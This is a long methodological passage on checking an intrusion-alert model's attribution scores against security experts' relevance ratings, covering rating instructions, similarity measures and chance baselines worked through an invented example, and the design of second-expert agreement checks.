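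Palta and colleagues provide firmer evidence that machine-written text shifts ratings. They collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, each shown with an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, and compared them with earlier ratings made without arguments. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the arguments. On the five-step scale, an argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points in one set of questions and 1.08 in the other. An argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by 0.47 and 0.45. Arguments for a correct answer lowered its rating slightly, perhaps because people grow suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. A row of relevance scores is less persuasive than a paragraph of argument, so the effect on alert ratings may be smaller.

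Rating explanations directly has other problems. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared it with independent marking, using 100 pictures of cats and dogs. Ten people per picture outlined the areas that best showed the animal. Another 200 people saw heat maps of the areas that an image classifier relied on and rated them from 1 to 10. Nobody gave a heat map less than 3, though several scored below 0.3 out of 1 against the independent outlines. The correlation between the two kinds of judgement was only 0.43.

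The raters penalized heat maps more for missing part of the animal than for including background. They also seemed to react to style, because they rated LIME's blocky maps differently from another method's smooth ones in a way that the outlines didn't justify. This doesn't prove that the outlines were right and the ratings wrong, since both came from people and the questions differed. But a preference for smooth pictures has nothing to do with where the animal is. As Mohseni and colleagues point out, every new set of heat maps also needs new raters, while the outlines can be reused.

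Experts can see the model's scores once they have finished rating, and their comments may be valuable, but they shouldn't be able to change their ratings afterward.

### One list for all alerts

Rating every alert separately takes experts a lot of time. It is quicker to ask them once which kinds of information matter in general. Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues did this with the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025).

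Kalakoti and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 groups of alerts, half of them important and half irrelevant. Every group had the same columns of data, such as port numbers and the number of alerts. The centre's analysts named five columns that matter for judging an alert's importance: the identity of the detection rule, how often it fires per day, two measures of how similar the alerts are to others, and whether a clustering program marked them as unusual. The researchers then applied four attribution methods to 2,000 cases and checked how many of these five columns appeared in each method's top five. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response with its response to a reference input, included 68% of the analysts' columns on average. The figure was 53% for LIME, 47% for SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and 34% for Integrated Gradients.

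They also measured the share of the total attribution that fell on the five columns. DeepLIFT's average was 0.78, but its standard deviation was about 25, far too large for a share between 0 and 1. Positive and negative scores probably cancelled out in some cases, leaving a total near zero to divide by, so the top-five results are easier to trust.

Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the match with the analysts' list validates the explanations. The match is some evidence that the methods pick out sensible columns. But a method that named the analysts' five columns for every alert would get a perfect score without explaining any particular alert. A method would also lose points for correctly naming a sixth column that an unusual alert depended on.

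This matters even more for context events, because a program download may be essential for understanding one alert and irrelevant to the next. A list made once can't capture that difference, but it is still useful for a first check, such as whether a model gives high weights to event types that no analyst would ever care about.

### An instruction sheet for the invented example

The following sheet applies these choices to the office computer with five context events. The experts see only the model's input and rate each event type from 0 to 1.

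> This computer triggered an alert by connecting to a server that belongs to a known attacker.
>
> These events happened earlier on the same computer, once each: failed login, program download, self-signed certificate, unapproved DNS server and software-update check. The time of each event is next to its name.
>
> 1. Use only this page and your general experience. Do not look up other records.
> 2. Is the alert part of an attack? Answer yes, no or can't tell.
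> 3. Do any of the earlier events make an attack more likely? Answer yes, none of them, or can't tell. Continue only if you answered yes.
> 4. Imagine explaining to a colleague why this could be an attack. Score each type of event 0 if you would leave it out, 0.5 if you would mention it as a supporting detail, or 1 if it would be a main reason. Several types can have the same score, and the scores don't have to add up to a set total.
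> 5. If an event suggests a harmless explanation, score it 0 and say so in the comments.
> 6. Work alone. You will see the model's scores after you have handed in all your ratings.

Under these definitions, expert 1 considers the download a main reason and the certificate a supporting detail, while expert 2 considers both main reasons. An expert who thinks either event would be enough on its own can give both a 1, which the removal test would not allow.

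The researchers should start with a pilot round of perhaps ten alerts that they will not use in the main study. Both experts rate these independently and then compare their answers. If expert 1 chose 0.5 for the certificate because self-signed certificates are common on that network, the experts really disagree, and the researchers should not try to resolve it. If expert 1 thought that only one event could get a 1, the sheet was unclear and needs rewriting. Shen and colleagues went further: senior annotators scored every marking, sent weak ones back for up to three rounds of correction and discarded any that still fell short. That suits a polished test set, but in an agreement study it would remove the disagreements that the researchers want to measure. After the pilot, they should fix the wording, discard the pilot ratings and stop the experts from discussing cases until both have finished.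 They should also publish the full sheet with the results, since readers can't interpret the ratings without knowing what the experts were asked.

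## Measuring how similar two sets of scores are

Researchers use many formulas to measure how similar two relevance vectors are. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations automatically. The most common approach, with 119 publications, compares explanations with reference answers, which come either from people or from data built so that the right answer is known. The formulas include cosine similarity, various distances, rank correlations, overlap between the top-scored inputs, and precision and recall. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on when to use each one, and few clear thresholds for a good score.

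The choice of similarity measure matters a lot. In the invented example, the similarity between the model and expert 1 ranges from 0.43 to 0.87 across the measures below, even though all of them give 1 for identical vectors.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats each vector as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows. One multiplies the two scores for each event, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

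cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The model's vector is (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and expert 1's is (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). Multiplying the matching scores gives 0.5 for the download, 0.05 for the certificate and 0 for everything else, which add up to 0.55. The vectors' lengths are √0.32 ≈ 0.566 and √1.25 ≈ 1.118. Dividing 0.55 by the product of the lengths gives a cosine similarity of about 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the model and expert 2, and 0.95 for the two experts.

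Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two score vectors, which removes any difference in overall scale. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) recommends it for comparing word counts for this reason, since a rare word and a common one can mean the same thing. It also makes the model's scores comparable with the experts', despite their different scales. However, it cannot distinguish an expert who rates two events 0.1 each from one who rates both 1.

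Cosine similarity stays the same when every score in a vector is multiplied by the same positive number, but it can change when the same number is subtracted from every score. Min-max scaling, which Dembinsky and colleagues list as a common preparatory step, involves such a subtraction because it rescales each vector so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It turns the model's vector into (0, 1, 0, 0.25, 0) and lowers the cosine with expert 2 from 0.75 to 0.69. Researchers who rescale scores should therefore report which method they used.

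Because the formula squares the scores, large ones dominate. The download has half of the weight but accounts for 78% of the squared length of the model's vector. A high cosine mostly means the two vectors have their highest scores on the same one or two events.

Teuwen and colleagues used cosine similarity because it is common and well understood. They point out that it can't fall below 0 here, since neither the experts' scores nor DeepCASE's are negative. Gradients and Shapley values can be negative, so with them cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. If the experts rated only evidence of an attack, setting negative attributions to 0 before computing cosine similarity is probably fairest, because the experts had no way to give negative ratings.

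Pearson's correlation subtracts each vector's average from its scores before calculating the cosine, so it measures whether both vectors are above average for the same events. It is 0.81 for the model and expert 1, 0.53 for the model and expert 2, and 0.92 for the two experts. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), which compared two attribution methods on sleep recordings, found that Pearson and cosine typically ranked the recording channels similarly.

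### Comparing shares of relevance

The L1 distance, which DeepCASE also uses for clustering, adds up the absolute differences between two vectors. It is sensitive to scale, so we first divide each expert's ratings by their total. Expert 1's ratings become (0, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0). They differ from the model's scores by 0.1, 0.17, 0.23, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8.

The distance is 0 when two vectors have identical shares and 2 when they have no event in common. With some of the clustering limits that worked best for Teuwen and colleagues, DeepCASE would count two alerts at a distance of 2 as neighbours.

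Subtracting half the distance from 1 gives the overlap, here 0.6. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for each event gives the same result, with 0.5 for the download and 0.1 for the certificate.

The model's L1 distance from each expert is 0.8, although cosine put it much closer to expert 1. Expert 2 gives the download and the certificate shares of 0.5 each. The model matches the download share but misses the certificate share by 0.4. Against expert 1, it misses the two shares by 0.17 and 0.23. L1 distance counts one large miss the same as two moderate ones with the same total, while cosine penalizes the large one more.

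A simpler measure is the share of the model's weight that falls on events the expert marked as relevant at all. Expert 1 marked the download and the certificate, and the model gave them 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. This equals the overlap only because the model gave neither event more weight than expert 1 did. A model that put all its weight on the certificate would score 1 on this measure but have an overlap of 0.33. The measure ignores how the weight is divided among the marked events, so it suits yes/no ratings.

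### Rankings

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Events with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy, so expert 1's three zeros, in places 3, 4 and 5, all get rank 4. In table order, expert 1's ranks are (4, 1, 2, 4, 4) and the model's are (4, 1, 4, 2, 4). The correlation is 0.50 between the model and expert 1, 0.32 between the model and expert 2, and 0.97 between the two experts.

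Kendall's tau compares events two at a time. Of the ten possible pairs, the model and expert 1 put four in the same order and one, the certificate and the DNS server, in opposite orders. The other five are tied in at least one vector. The version that corrects for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, N the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ the number tied in each vector. Each vector has three tied pairs, so tau is (4 − 1) / √(7 × 7), or 0.43.

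Rankings ignore how large the differences between scores are. This is useful if the scales can't be trusted, but it is a serious weakness when most events are irrelevant, because tiny differences between their scores can change the ranking. The model gave the failed login, the certificate and the update check 0.1 each. Real attention weights are rarely exactly equal, so suppose the three scores were 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099 instead. Spearman's correlation with expert 1 then ranges from 0.22 to 0.67, depending on which event gets which score, while cosine similarity stays at 0.87. Rounding the model's scores before ranking them prevents most of this variation.

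Another option is to compare only the top of each list. The model's top two events are the download and the DNS server, and expert 1's are the download and the certificate, so they share one of two. This measure suits a product that will show analysts only two events, but it doesn't account for the order of those two or for anything ranked below them.

The number of events compared should not exceed the number the expert marked. If we compare the top three in the example, three events tie for third place on expert 1's list and three tie for third on the model's, so the overlap could be one, two or three events depending on how we break the ties. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) uses alphabetical order to choose which tied items to include. Here, that would put "failed login" third on both lists and count it as agreement, although expert 1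 rated it 0.

The same paper also compares how items rank within the top k, as well as which items appear there. Every item outside the top k of N gets the neutral rank (N + k + 1)/2, which is 4 for the top two of five. The certificate has rank 2 for expert 1 and rank 4 for the model, and the DNS server has rank 4 for expert 1 and rank 2 for the model. The rank differences add up to 4, and the maximum is 10, for two lists with nothing in common, so the similarity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A further refinement, rank-biased overlap, calculates the overlap at every list length and gives more weight to the top places.

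### Yes/no markings

If the experts only marked events as relevant or not, researchers can treat the comparison as a search problem. Precision is the share of events the model picked that the expert marked. Recall is the share of events the expert marked that the model picked. With the model's top two as its picks, precision and recall against expert 1 are both 1/2. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

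F1 is also 0.5 here. Unlike cosine, precision and recall distinguish between picking irrelevant events and missing relevant ones. But the result depends on how many events the model is allowed to pick. If it picks only the download, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 rises to 0.67. If it picks all five events, precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57, which is still higher than for its top two. F1 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because a model can score well by marking every event, which explains nothing.

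### Why the measures disagree

The last column of this table gives the result for a vector with the same score for every event. For the top two, it gives the average for two events picked at random.

| Measure | Experts 1 and 2 | Model and expert 1 | Model and expert 2 | Equal scores and expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pearson | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.53 | undefined |
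| Spearman | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.32 | undefined |
| L1 distance (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Overlap of shares | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of top two in common | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weight on events the expert marked | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The experts' scores are closer to each other than to the model's on every measure, but the size of the gap varies widely. The model looks almost as good as a second expert on cosine similarity, but barely better than guessing on the top-two comparison.

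The most thorough comparison of such measures is in research on images. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compares eight measures for scoring saliency models, which predict where people will look in a picture. The data were 300 pictures and the eye movements of 39 people for each. In one experiment, the researchers deleted a random quarter of the brighter-than-average points from the correct map of where people looked. They then expressed the damage as a percentage of the distance between a perfect score and a chance score. Pearson's correlation worsened by 15%, the overlap of shares by 33%, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence by 122%. By the last measure, the map scored worse than chance even though it kept three-quarters of its brighter-than-average points.

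That last measure is Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), where q is the human share and p is the model's. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no weight to something people considered important. Such a large penalty makes sense if a score of 0 means "impossible", but it is far too harsh if 0 only means "not very relevant".

When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked real saliency models by each measure, Pearson, overlap and three others produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was among the measures that ranked the models differently. A follow-up, *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017), traced much of the disagreement to the maps rather than the measures. Once the researchers converted each model's output into the form that suited each measure, the rankings became much more consistent, though not identical. Scaling expert ratings to shares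 before calculating an L1 distance is a similar but smaller adjustment.

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation, or a close variant, for general use, partly because it penalizes misses and false alarms equally. Their recommendation may not carry over to alerts, because an alert has far fewer events than a picture has points. It makes more sense to choose a measure based on what one wants to know. Overlap of shares fits DeepCASE well, because the exact division of weight determines which cluster an alert joins. The top-two comparison is closer to analysts' experience if they will see only a short list, and recall is the obvious choice if the concern is that the model overlooks evidence. Rank correlations are better for long contexts in which experts have used many different ratings. Cosine is a reasonable summary and allows comparison with Teuwen and colleagues, if it is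 reported with a baseline.

Dembinsky and colleagues also advise using several complementary measures. Researchers should still choose the main one before they see any results, as with the attribution method.

### What uninformative scores would get

A vector that gives all five events the same score contains no information about which events matter, yet its cosine with expert 1's scores is 1.5 / (√5 × √1.25) = 0.60, which could be mistaken for moderate similarity. Its cosine with expert 2's scores is 0.63.

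*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so their cosine is close to 0. That is true when scores can be negative and cancel out, but non-negative scores can't cancel, so the cosine expected by chance is well above 0.

Equal scores get an even higher cosine similarity in shorter contexts. If an expert marks k of n events as equally relevant, equal scores get a cosine of √(k/n). With expert 1's ratings of 1 and 0.5 and zeros for the rest, equal scores get 0.30 in a context of twenty events, 0.42 with ten, 0.60 with five, 0.77 with three and 0.95 with two, which equals the similarity between the two experts. With one event, cosine is always 1 as long as neither score is 0. An average over many alerts can therefore be high just because many contexts are short.

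For DeepCASE, n is the number of different event types in the context. Its vectors have an entry for every event type in the data, but nearly all of these are 0. Spreading the equal scores over hundreds of types absent from the context would lower the chance level to nearly 0 and make the model look much better than it is. The absent types don't affect the cosine between model and expert, but including them would inflate Pearson's correlation from 0.81 towards 0.87.

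Calculating (s − c) / (1 − c) removes the chance level, where s is the similarity and c is the similarity that equal scores get. This gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement over equal scores. The experts' cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.87, and the model's cosine of 0.87 with expert 1 becomes 0.67. The model's overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.33. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa apply the same correction to agreement over a whole set of cases.

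Random scores are also uninformative, and the baseline can change a lot depending on how chance is defined. Cancer researchers often use cosine to compare patterns of mutations, and *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator* gives 0.75 as the average for two random non-negative vectors. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product of two scores is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so their ratio is 0.75. The model's similarity to expert 2 is also 0.75, but comparing it with this baseline would be too harsh because the expert's ratings, unlike the random scores, are mostly zeros.

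*Distinct mutational signatures characterize concurrent loss of polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair* handles this better by shuffling the entries of the real vectors 10,000 times, which preserves the number of zeros. The invented alert is small enough to check by hand. There are 20 ways to place a 1 and a 0.5 among five events, and the average cosine with the model is 0.47. But 4 of the 20 arrangements reach 0.87 or more, so the model had a 20% chance of matching expert 1 this well by luck, which makes a single alert weak evidence of agreement.

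*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017), a paper on comparing groupings, warns that a random baseline can be "not random enough" or otherwise unsuitable, and that hardly any studies justify their choice of baseline. When one grouping serves as a reference, the paper suggests keeping it fixed and randomizing only the other.

A tougher baseline is to shuffle the expert's ratings across alerts, so that researchers compare the model's scores for one alert with the ratings the expert gave the same event types in other alerts. This preserves the expert's habits but removes everything specific to the alert. Suppose that expert 1 usually rates a program download 1 and the other four event types 0. That vector, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), has a cosine of 0.88 with the model's scores, compared with 0.87 for the ratings expert 1 gave to this alert. The result would then show that the model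 has learned that downloads are important, but not that it can explain this alert. If some event types appear in only one alert, researchers have to leave them out or borrow ratings from similar types, and they should report how often they did so.

Bylinskii and colleagues used both kinds of baseline. One of their measures was the probability that a point someone looked at scores higher than a point nobody looked at, which is 0.50 when all points score the same. On this measure, the map of a different picture got 0.68, predicting that people look at the middle got 0.78, and using one person's eye movements to predict everyone else's got 0.80. On overlap of shares, predicting the middle did better than using one person's eye movements, 0.45 to 0.38. A model can therefore score well by learning what is usually relevant.

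Comparing published results with a simple baseline can change how good they look. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, compared attribution methods with human markings of film reviews. Their own method had the best F1 score, 0.473, and the others scored between 0.425 and 0.436. The annotators had marked 31.4% of the words on average. If that share was similar in every review, marking every word would give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.48. None of the methods clearly beats that baseline on F1.

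The second measure, mean average precision, is higher when a method ranks the marked words first. A random ranking would score roughly 0.31, and the paper's method scored 0.469, so it did better than chance. The order of the other methods also changed between the two measures. LIME was slightly ahead of a method based on Shapley values on F1 (0.436 to 0.428) but well behind it on mean average precision (0.380 to 0.439).

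### When the expert rates every event 0

If an expert considers no event relevant, the rating vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and its magnitude is 0. The cosine formula then divides 0 by 0, so *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, defines it only for "two nonzero attribution vectors". Correlation is also undefined, because it requires both vectors to vary.

If both experts rate every event 0, they agree completely, but some software returns a similarity of 0 without a warning, which indicates total disagreement. Researchers need to choose their own rule for this case.

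The simplest option is to exclude these alerts and report how many there were, but this removes the cases in which DeepCASE's weights are most misleading.

A second option is to give these alerts a separate score for how evenly the model spread its weight. The Shannon equitability index, which *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* applies to mutations, works for this:

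E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

The index is 1 if all n events have the same weight and 0 if one event has all the weight. It can be high even when the weights are quite uneven. The model's vector in the example gets 0.84, although half its weight is on the download. A vector with 0.9 on one event and the rest divided equally among the others would get 0.29.

The third option adds a "nothing" slot to each vector. An expert who finds no event relevant gets a 1 in the slot, and every other rating gets a 0 there. Two experts who both answer "none" then have a cosine of 1, and if only one of them does, the cosine is 0. This works well between experts, but it is unfair to DeepCASE, which has no such slot when the context is full and so always scores 0 against a "none" rating. When the context is short, one could fill the slot with DeepCASE's weight on the dummy entry "NO CONTEXT", but then the score would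 depend on how many events preceded the alert.

The rule can change the result noticeably. Suppose two experts rate ten alerts, and their scores have an average cosine of 0.80 on the first eight. On the ninth, both answer "none", and on the tenth only one does. Excluding the last two leaves the average at 0.80, using the "nothing" slot gives 0.74, and software that sets their cosines to zero gives 0.64.

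When comparing the model with an expert, it is probably best to exclude these alerts, state how many were excluded, and report the evenness score beside the main result. When comparing experts with each other, the "nothing" slot uses more of the data. But the two results are comparable only if both use the same rule and the same alerts.

### Reporting more than the average

Researchers should calculate similarity separately for each alert, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does for its test cases, rather than pool the events of all alerts into one vector. Pooling would give an alert with twenty events more weight than one with three.

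The usual next step is to take the mean, which can hide large differences between alerts. Ten alerts with a cosine of 0.6 each have the same mean as six perfect matches and four complete misses. Every explanation is mediocre in the first case, while in the second most are excellent but the rest would send an analyst after the wrong events. It would be worth finding out what those four misses have in common. Dembinsky and colleagues mention using the lowest score instead of the mean, but with human ratings the lowest score may only reflect one slip by the expert.

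Teuwen and colleagues plotted cumulative distributions instead. For each similarity value from 0 to 1, the curve shows the share of alerts with that value or less. Readers can see how many explanations were close to perfect and how many were far off, and can compare two curves without agreeing on a threshold for "good".

The same plot should include a curve for each chance baseline. If the model's curve nearly coincides with the curve for ratings shuffled across alerts, a high mean is little evidence of agreement on individual alerts. Separate curves for short and long contexts are also useful, because a cosine of 0.9, which would be remarkable with twenty events, is close to meaningless with two.

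## Having a second expert label a sample

Having a second expert label a sample tests how much the ratings depend on who gives them. Much of the advice on doing this comes from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which people sort news stories or posts into categories by written rules. Lacy, Watson and colleagues argue in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (2015) that the check tests the rules more than the people, because anyone who repeats the study will use the same rules with different people.

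For alerts, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Both experts complete the pilot round, and the researchers fix the instructions.
2. Expert 1 rates all the alerts in the study.
3. The researchers draw a random sample of these alerts. Expert 1 doesn't know beforehand which ones they will pick.
4. Expert 2 rates the sample with the same instructions and information, without seeing expert 1's ratings or the model's scores.
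5. The researchers calculate the agreement and save both sets of ratings unchanged.
6. Only then do the experts discuss the alerts on which they disagreed.

Expert 1 might take more care over alerts that a colleague will check, so the sample is kept secret. Giving each expert the alerts in a different random order also helps, because they then don't both get tired at the same ones.

### Choosing the second expert

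Expert 2 should be qualified to do expert 1's job. Lacy and colleagues want at least one rater who did not help write the instructions, because anyone who did has in effect had extra training and may follow unwritten rules. The same concern applies to anyone who built the model.

A colleague from the first expert's security operations centre knows the network and its usual false alarms, but may also share the centre's habits. An expert from elsewhere is a tougher test of whether the ratings apply beyond that centre. However, that expert may disagree only because nobody mentioned, for example, that the organisation keeps an old Java version on purpose. If only one centre will use the model, the colleague is probably the better choice.

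Expert 2 has to rate the context events as well as give a verdict on the alert, because agreement on one is a poor guide to agreement on the other. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for two collections of online posts in which people labelled each post and highlighted the words that justified the label. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For Brazilian comments about politicians, alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlighted words. For HateXplain, a set of English posts, it was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the words. The HateXplain workers highlighted words only in posts labelled hateful or offensive, so its two figures cover different sets of posts.

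### Choosing the cases

A random sample keeps researchers from picking easy cases, even unconsciously. It also avoids the bias of reviewing only the labels that a classifier disputes. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, the classifier disagreed with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 posts. Two researchers reviewed the disputed posts and found problems with 335.

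This is a good way to find bad labels, but it can't show how common they are. Correcting all 335 labels in the classifier's favour would raise its accuracy from 69% to 86%. But nobody reviewed the 1,325 posts on which the classifier and the labels agreed. Some of those labels may also be wrong, and correcting them would lower the accuracy. The result would have the same bias if expert 2 rated only the alerts on which the model and expert 1 differed.

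A purely random sample may miss rare kinds of alert. Lacy and colleagues recommend drawing extra cases at random until every category appears. For DeepCASE, the categories could include rejected alerts, very short contexts and alerts for which expert 1 considered no event relevant. Researchers can also stratify the sample by setting a number of alerts for each category and drawing that many from it at random.

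The overall agreement rate then needs weighting by each group's share of the full set. Suppose rejected alerts make up 5% of the full set but half of the sample, and the experts agree closely on 50% of the rejected alerts and 90% of the others. The plain average is 70%, but the estimate for the full set is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 90% = 88%.

### How many cases

Researchers often have a second person label about 10% of a set, and Teuwen and colleagues' 11% is close to that. Some methods textbooks also recommend a fixed percentage, but Lacy and colleagues advise against it because 7% of 500 items is 35, which may be too few, while 7% of 10,000 is 700, which is probably more than necessary. A sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases it contains, and its share of the set matters very little unless that share is large.

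They refer readers to an equation that Lacy and Riffe published in 1996 for data in categories. It has four inputs: the total number of items, the desired confidence level, the desired precision, and a guess at the agreement that a check of every item would find. An ordinary survey formula uses the same four:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), where n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

N is the total number of cases, p the expected agreement, d the margin of error, and 1.96 the value for 95% confidence. If p is 60% and d is 10 percentage points, the researchers need about 48 cases out of 100, 80 out of 616 or 91 out of 10,000. The 10% rule would give 10, 62 and 1,000 cases.

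Suppose two experts rate the same 68 alerts and agree closely on 60% of them, with close agreement defined beforehand as, say, a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate then runs from about 48% to 71%, which is wide for a check meant to validate the reference ratings.

Even this interval is too narrow if the alerts resemble each other. One attack can set off dozens of alerts with nearly the same context, and experts who agree on the first will probably agree on the rest. Teuwen and colleagues' 616 attack alerts, for example, came from just ten replayed attacks. The standard correction divides the number of cases by

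1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of sampled cases per incident and r is the correlation within an incident. At r = 0, agreement on one alert is no guide to agreement on another from the same incident. At r = 1, the experts agree on either all of an incident's alerts or none.

If the 68 alerts come from ten incidents, m is 6.8. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 5.8 × 0.5 = 3.9, so the 68 alerts contain as much information as about 17 independent ones.

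| Correlation within an incident | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval for 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 48% to 71% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 45% to 73% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 37% to 79% |
| 1 | 10 | 31% to 83% |

These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable in small samples than the textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a correlation of 0.5, the textbook formula gives 37% to 83%. All the inputs are illustrative. The figure of 68 is 11% of 616, but the 60% and the correlations are invented. Researchers can estimate the correlation from their own data, but ten incidents will give only a rough value.

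Rating more alerts from the same incidents hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, doubling the sample from 68 to 136 alerts raises the equivalent number of independent alerts from about 17 to 19, and with ten incidents it cannot exceed 20. Three alerts per incident, or 30 in total, are already equivalent to 15. If the 68 alerts came from 34 incidents, with two from each, they would be equivalent to about 45. Expert 2's time is therefore better spent on a few alerts from each of many incidents. If the data contain only ten incidents, the researchers should say so next to the agreement figure.

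### Agreement before and after discussion

Experts who discuss their disagreements and then rate again nearly always agree more. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported agreement before and after discussion in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They used attribution to investigate why language models chose a wrong word. Two annotators sorted each case by whether the reason was visible in the scores of the input words, only in a more detailed graph of the model's internal steps, or in neither.

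Before any discussion, the annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 instruction-following cases, 50.0% of 16 mathematics cases and 47.4% of 19 programming cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88.2% of 34 cases. These were all programming cases, so only the earlier programming figure is comparable. The 95% intervals for the two programming figures, 27% to 68% before and 73% to 95% after, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. In a second task, naming the type of failure, agreement on programming cases rose from 58.3% of 12 to 83.3% of 24, but the 95% intervals overlap.

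The 34 later cases do not appear to include the 19 earlier ones, since the study had about 53 usable programming cases, which equals 19 plus 34. If so, the annotators could not simply repeat what they had settled in the discussion, and 88.2% is a fair estimate of how well these two people agree after aligning their definitions. It is not evidence that two people would agree if they had only the original written definitions. The best estimate of that agreement for programming is 47.4%.

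Agreement means much less when people relabel the same cases. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, annotators marked the words that justified each label. Their agreement was between 61% and 80% in the first rounds. The researchers then held guidance sessions and had the annotators redo the dataset, which raised the agreement. This is reasonable for training data, where consistency itself is useful, but agreement would also have risen if one annotator had given in to the others. In the invented example, expert 2 could lower the certificate's rating from 1 to 0.5 after talking to expert 1. This would raise the cosine similarity from 0.95 to 1 without adding any information about the certificate.

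Lacy and colleagues require raters to practise on outside material until they agree well enough. If the raters then fail the agreement check on the study's own material, new raters have to redo the work. Few researchers have two more security experts available, so a more practical solution is to improve the instructions, have the same experts rate new alerts and publish the agreement from both rounds.

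The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* describes a loop in which researchers use a second coder's disagreements to revise the scheme, then check agreement again, until it is adequate. This works well for developing instructions, but the last agreement figure will tend to be too high. Suppose the experts' true rate of close agreement is 60% and the revisions have no effect. A batch of 20 cases still has a 25% chance of reaching 70% agreement, and the chance that at least one of four batches does so is 68%. After the loop ends, the researchers should measure agreement once more, on new cases, and report that figure whatever it is.

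### Settling disagreements

After calculating agreement, researchers may want a single rating for each disputed case. Lacy and colleagues list three methods: letting the author of the rules decide, having the raters talk until they reach a consensus, or choosing at random. They prefer choosing at random because the other two methods introduce an unknown amount of personal bias, and in a discussion the more senior or stubborn person may win.

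Averaging the two experts' relevance vectors is another neutral option. In the invented example, the average would be (0, 1, 0.75, 0, 0), which both experts would probably accept. But if one expert blames only the download and the other only the failed login, the average gives both events equal relevance, which neither expert believes. Teuwen and colleagues avoided the issue by using the first expert's ratings as the reference throughout. This is simple and treats every alert the same way, and researchers can separately compare the model with expert 2 on the sample.

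The discussion is still useful because it can reveal why the experts disagreed. For example, expert 1 may have misread the name of an event type. That mistake would also affect the alerts that only expert 1 rated, which are about 89% of all alerts if the sample is 11%. Expert 1 would need to re-rate every alert with that event type, because correcting only the sample would leave most of the errors in place and make the reference ratings look better than they are.

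### Experts who check a machine's draft

Marking events from scratch is slow, so researchers sometimes have a language model do it first and ask people to check the result. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, did this for part of the data used to test a new attribution method. The study reports alpha for three datasets:

| Dataset | Who marked the important words | Whose agreement alpha measures | Alpha |
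|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two people who checked 195 drafts | 0.84 |
| CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two people who checked 51 drafts | 0.64 |
| HateXplain (online posts) | People | The original dataset's workers | 0.46 |

Mihaila attributes the differences to the material, saying that words such as "excellent" are easy to spot, while hate speech is more subjective. That may well be true, but the procedures also differed, and two people who start from the same draft automatically agree wherever neither changes it.

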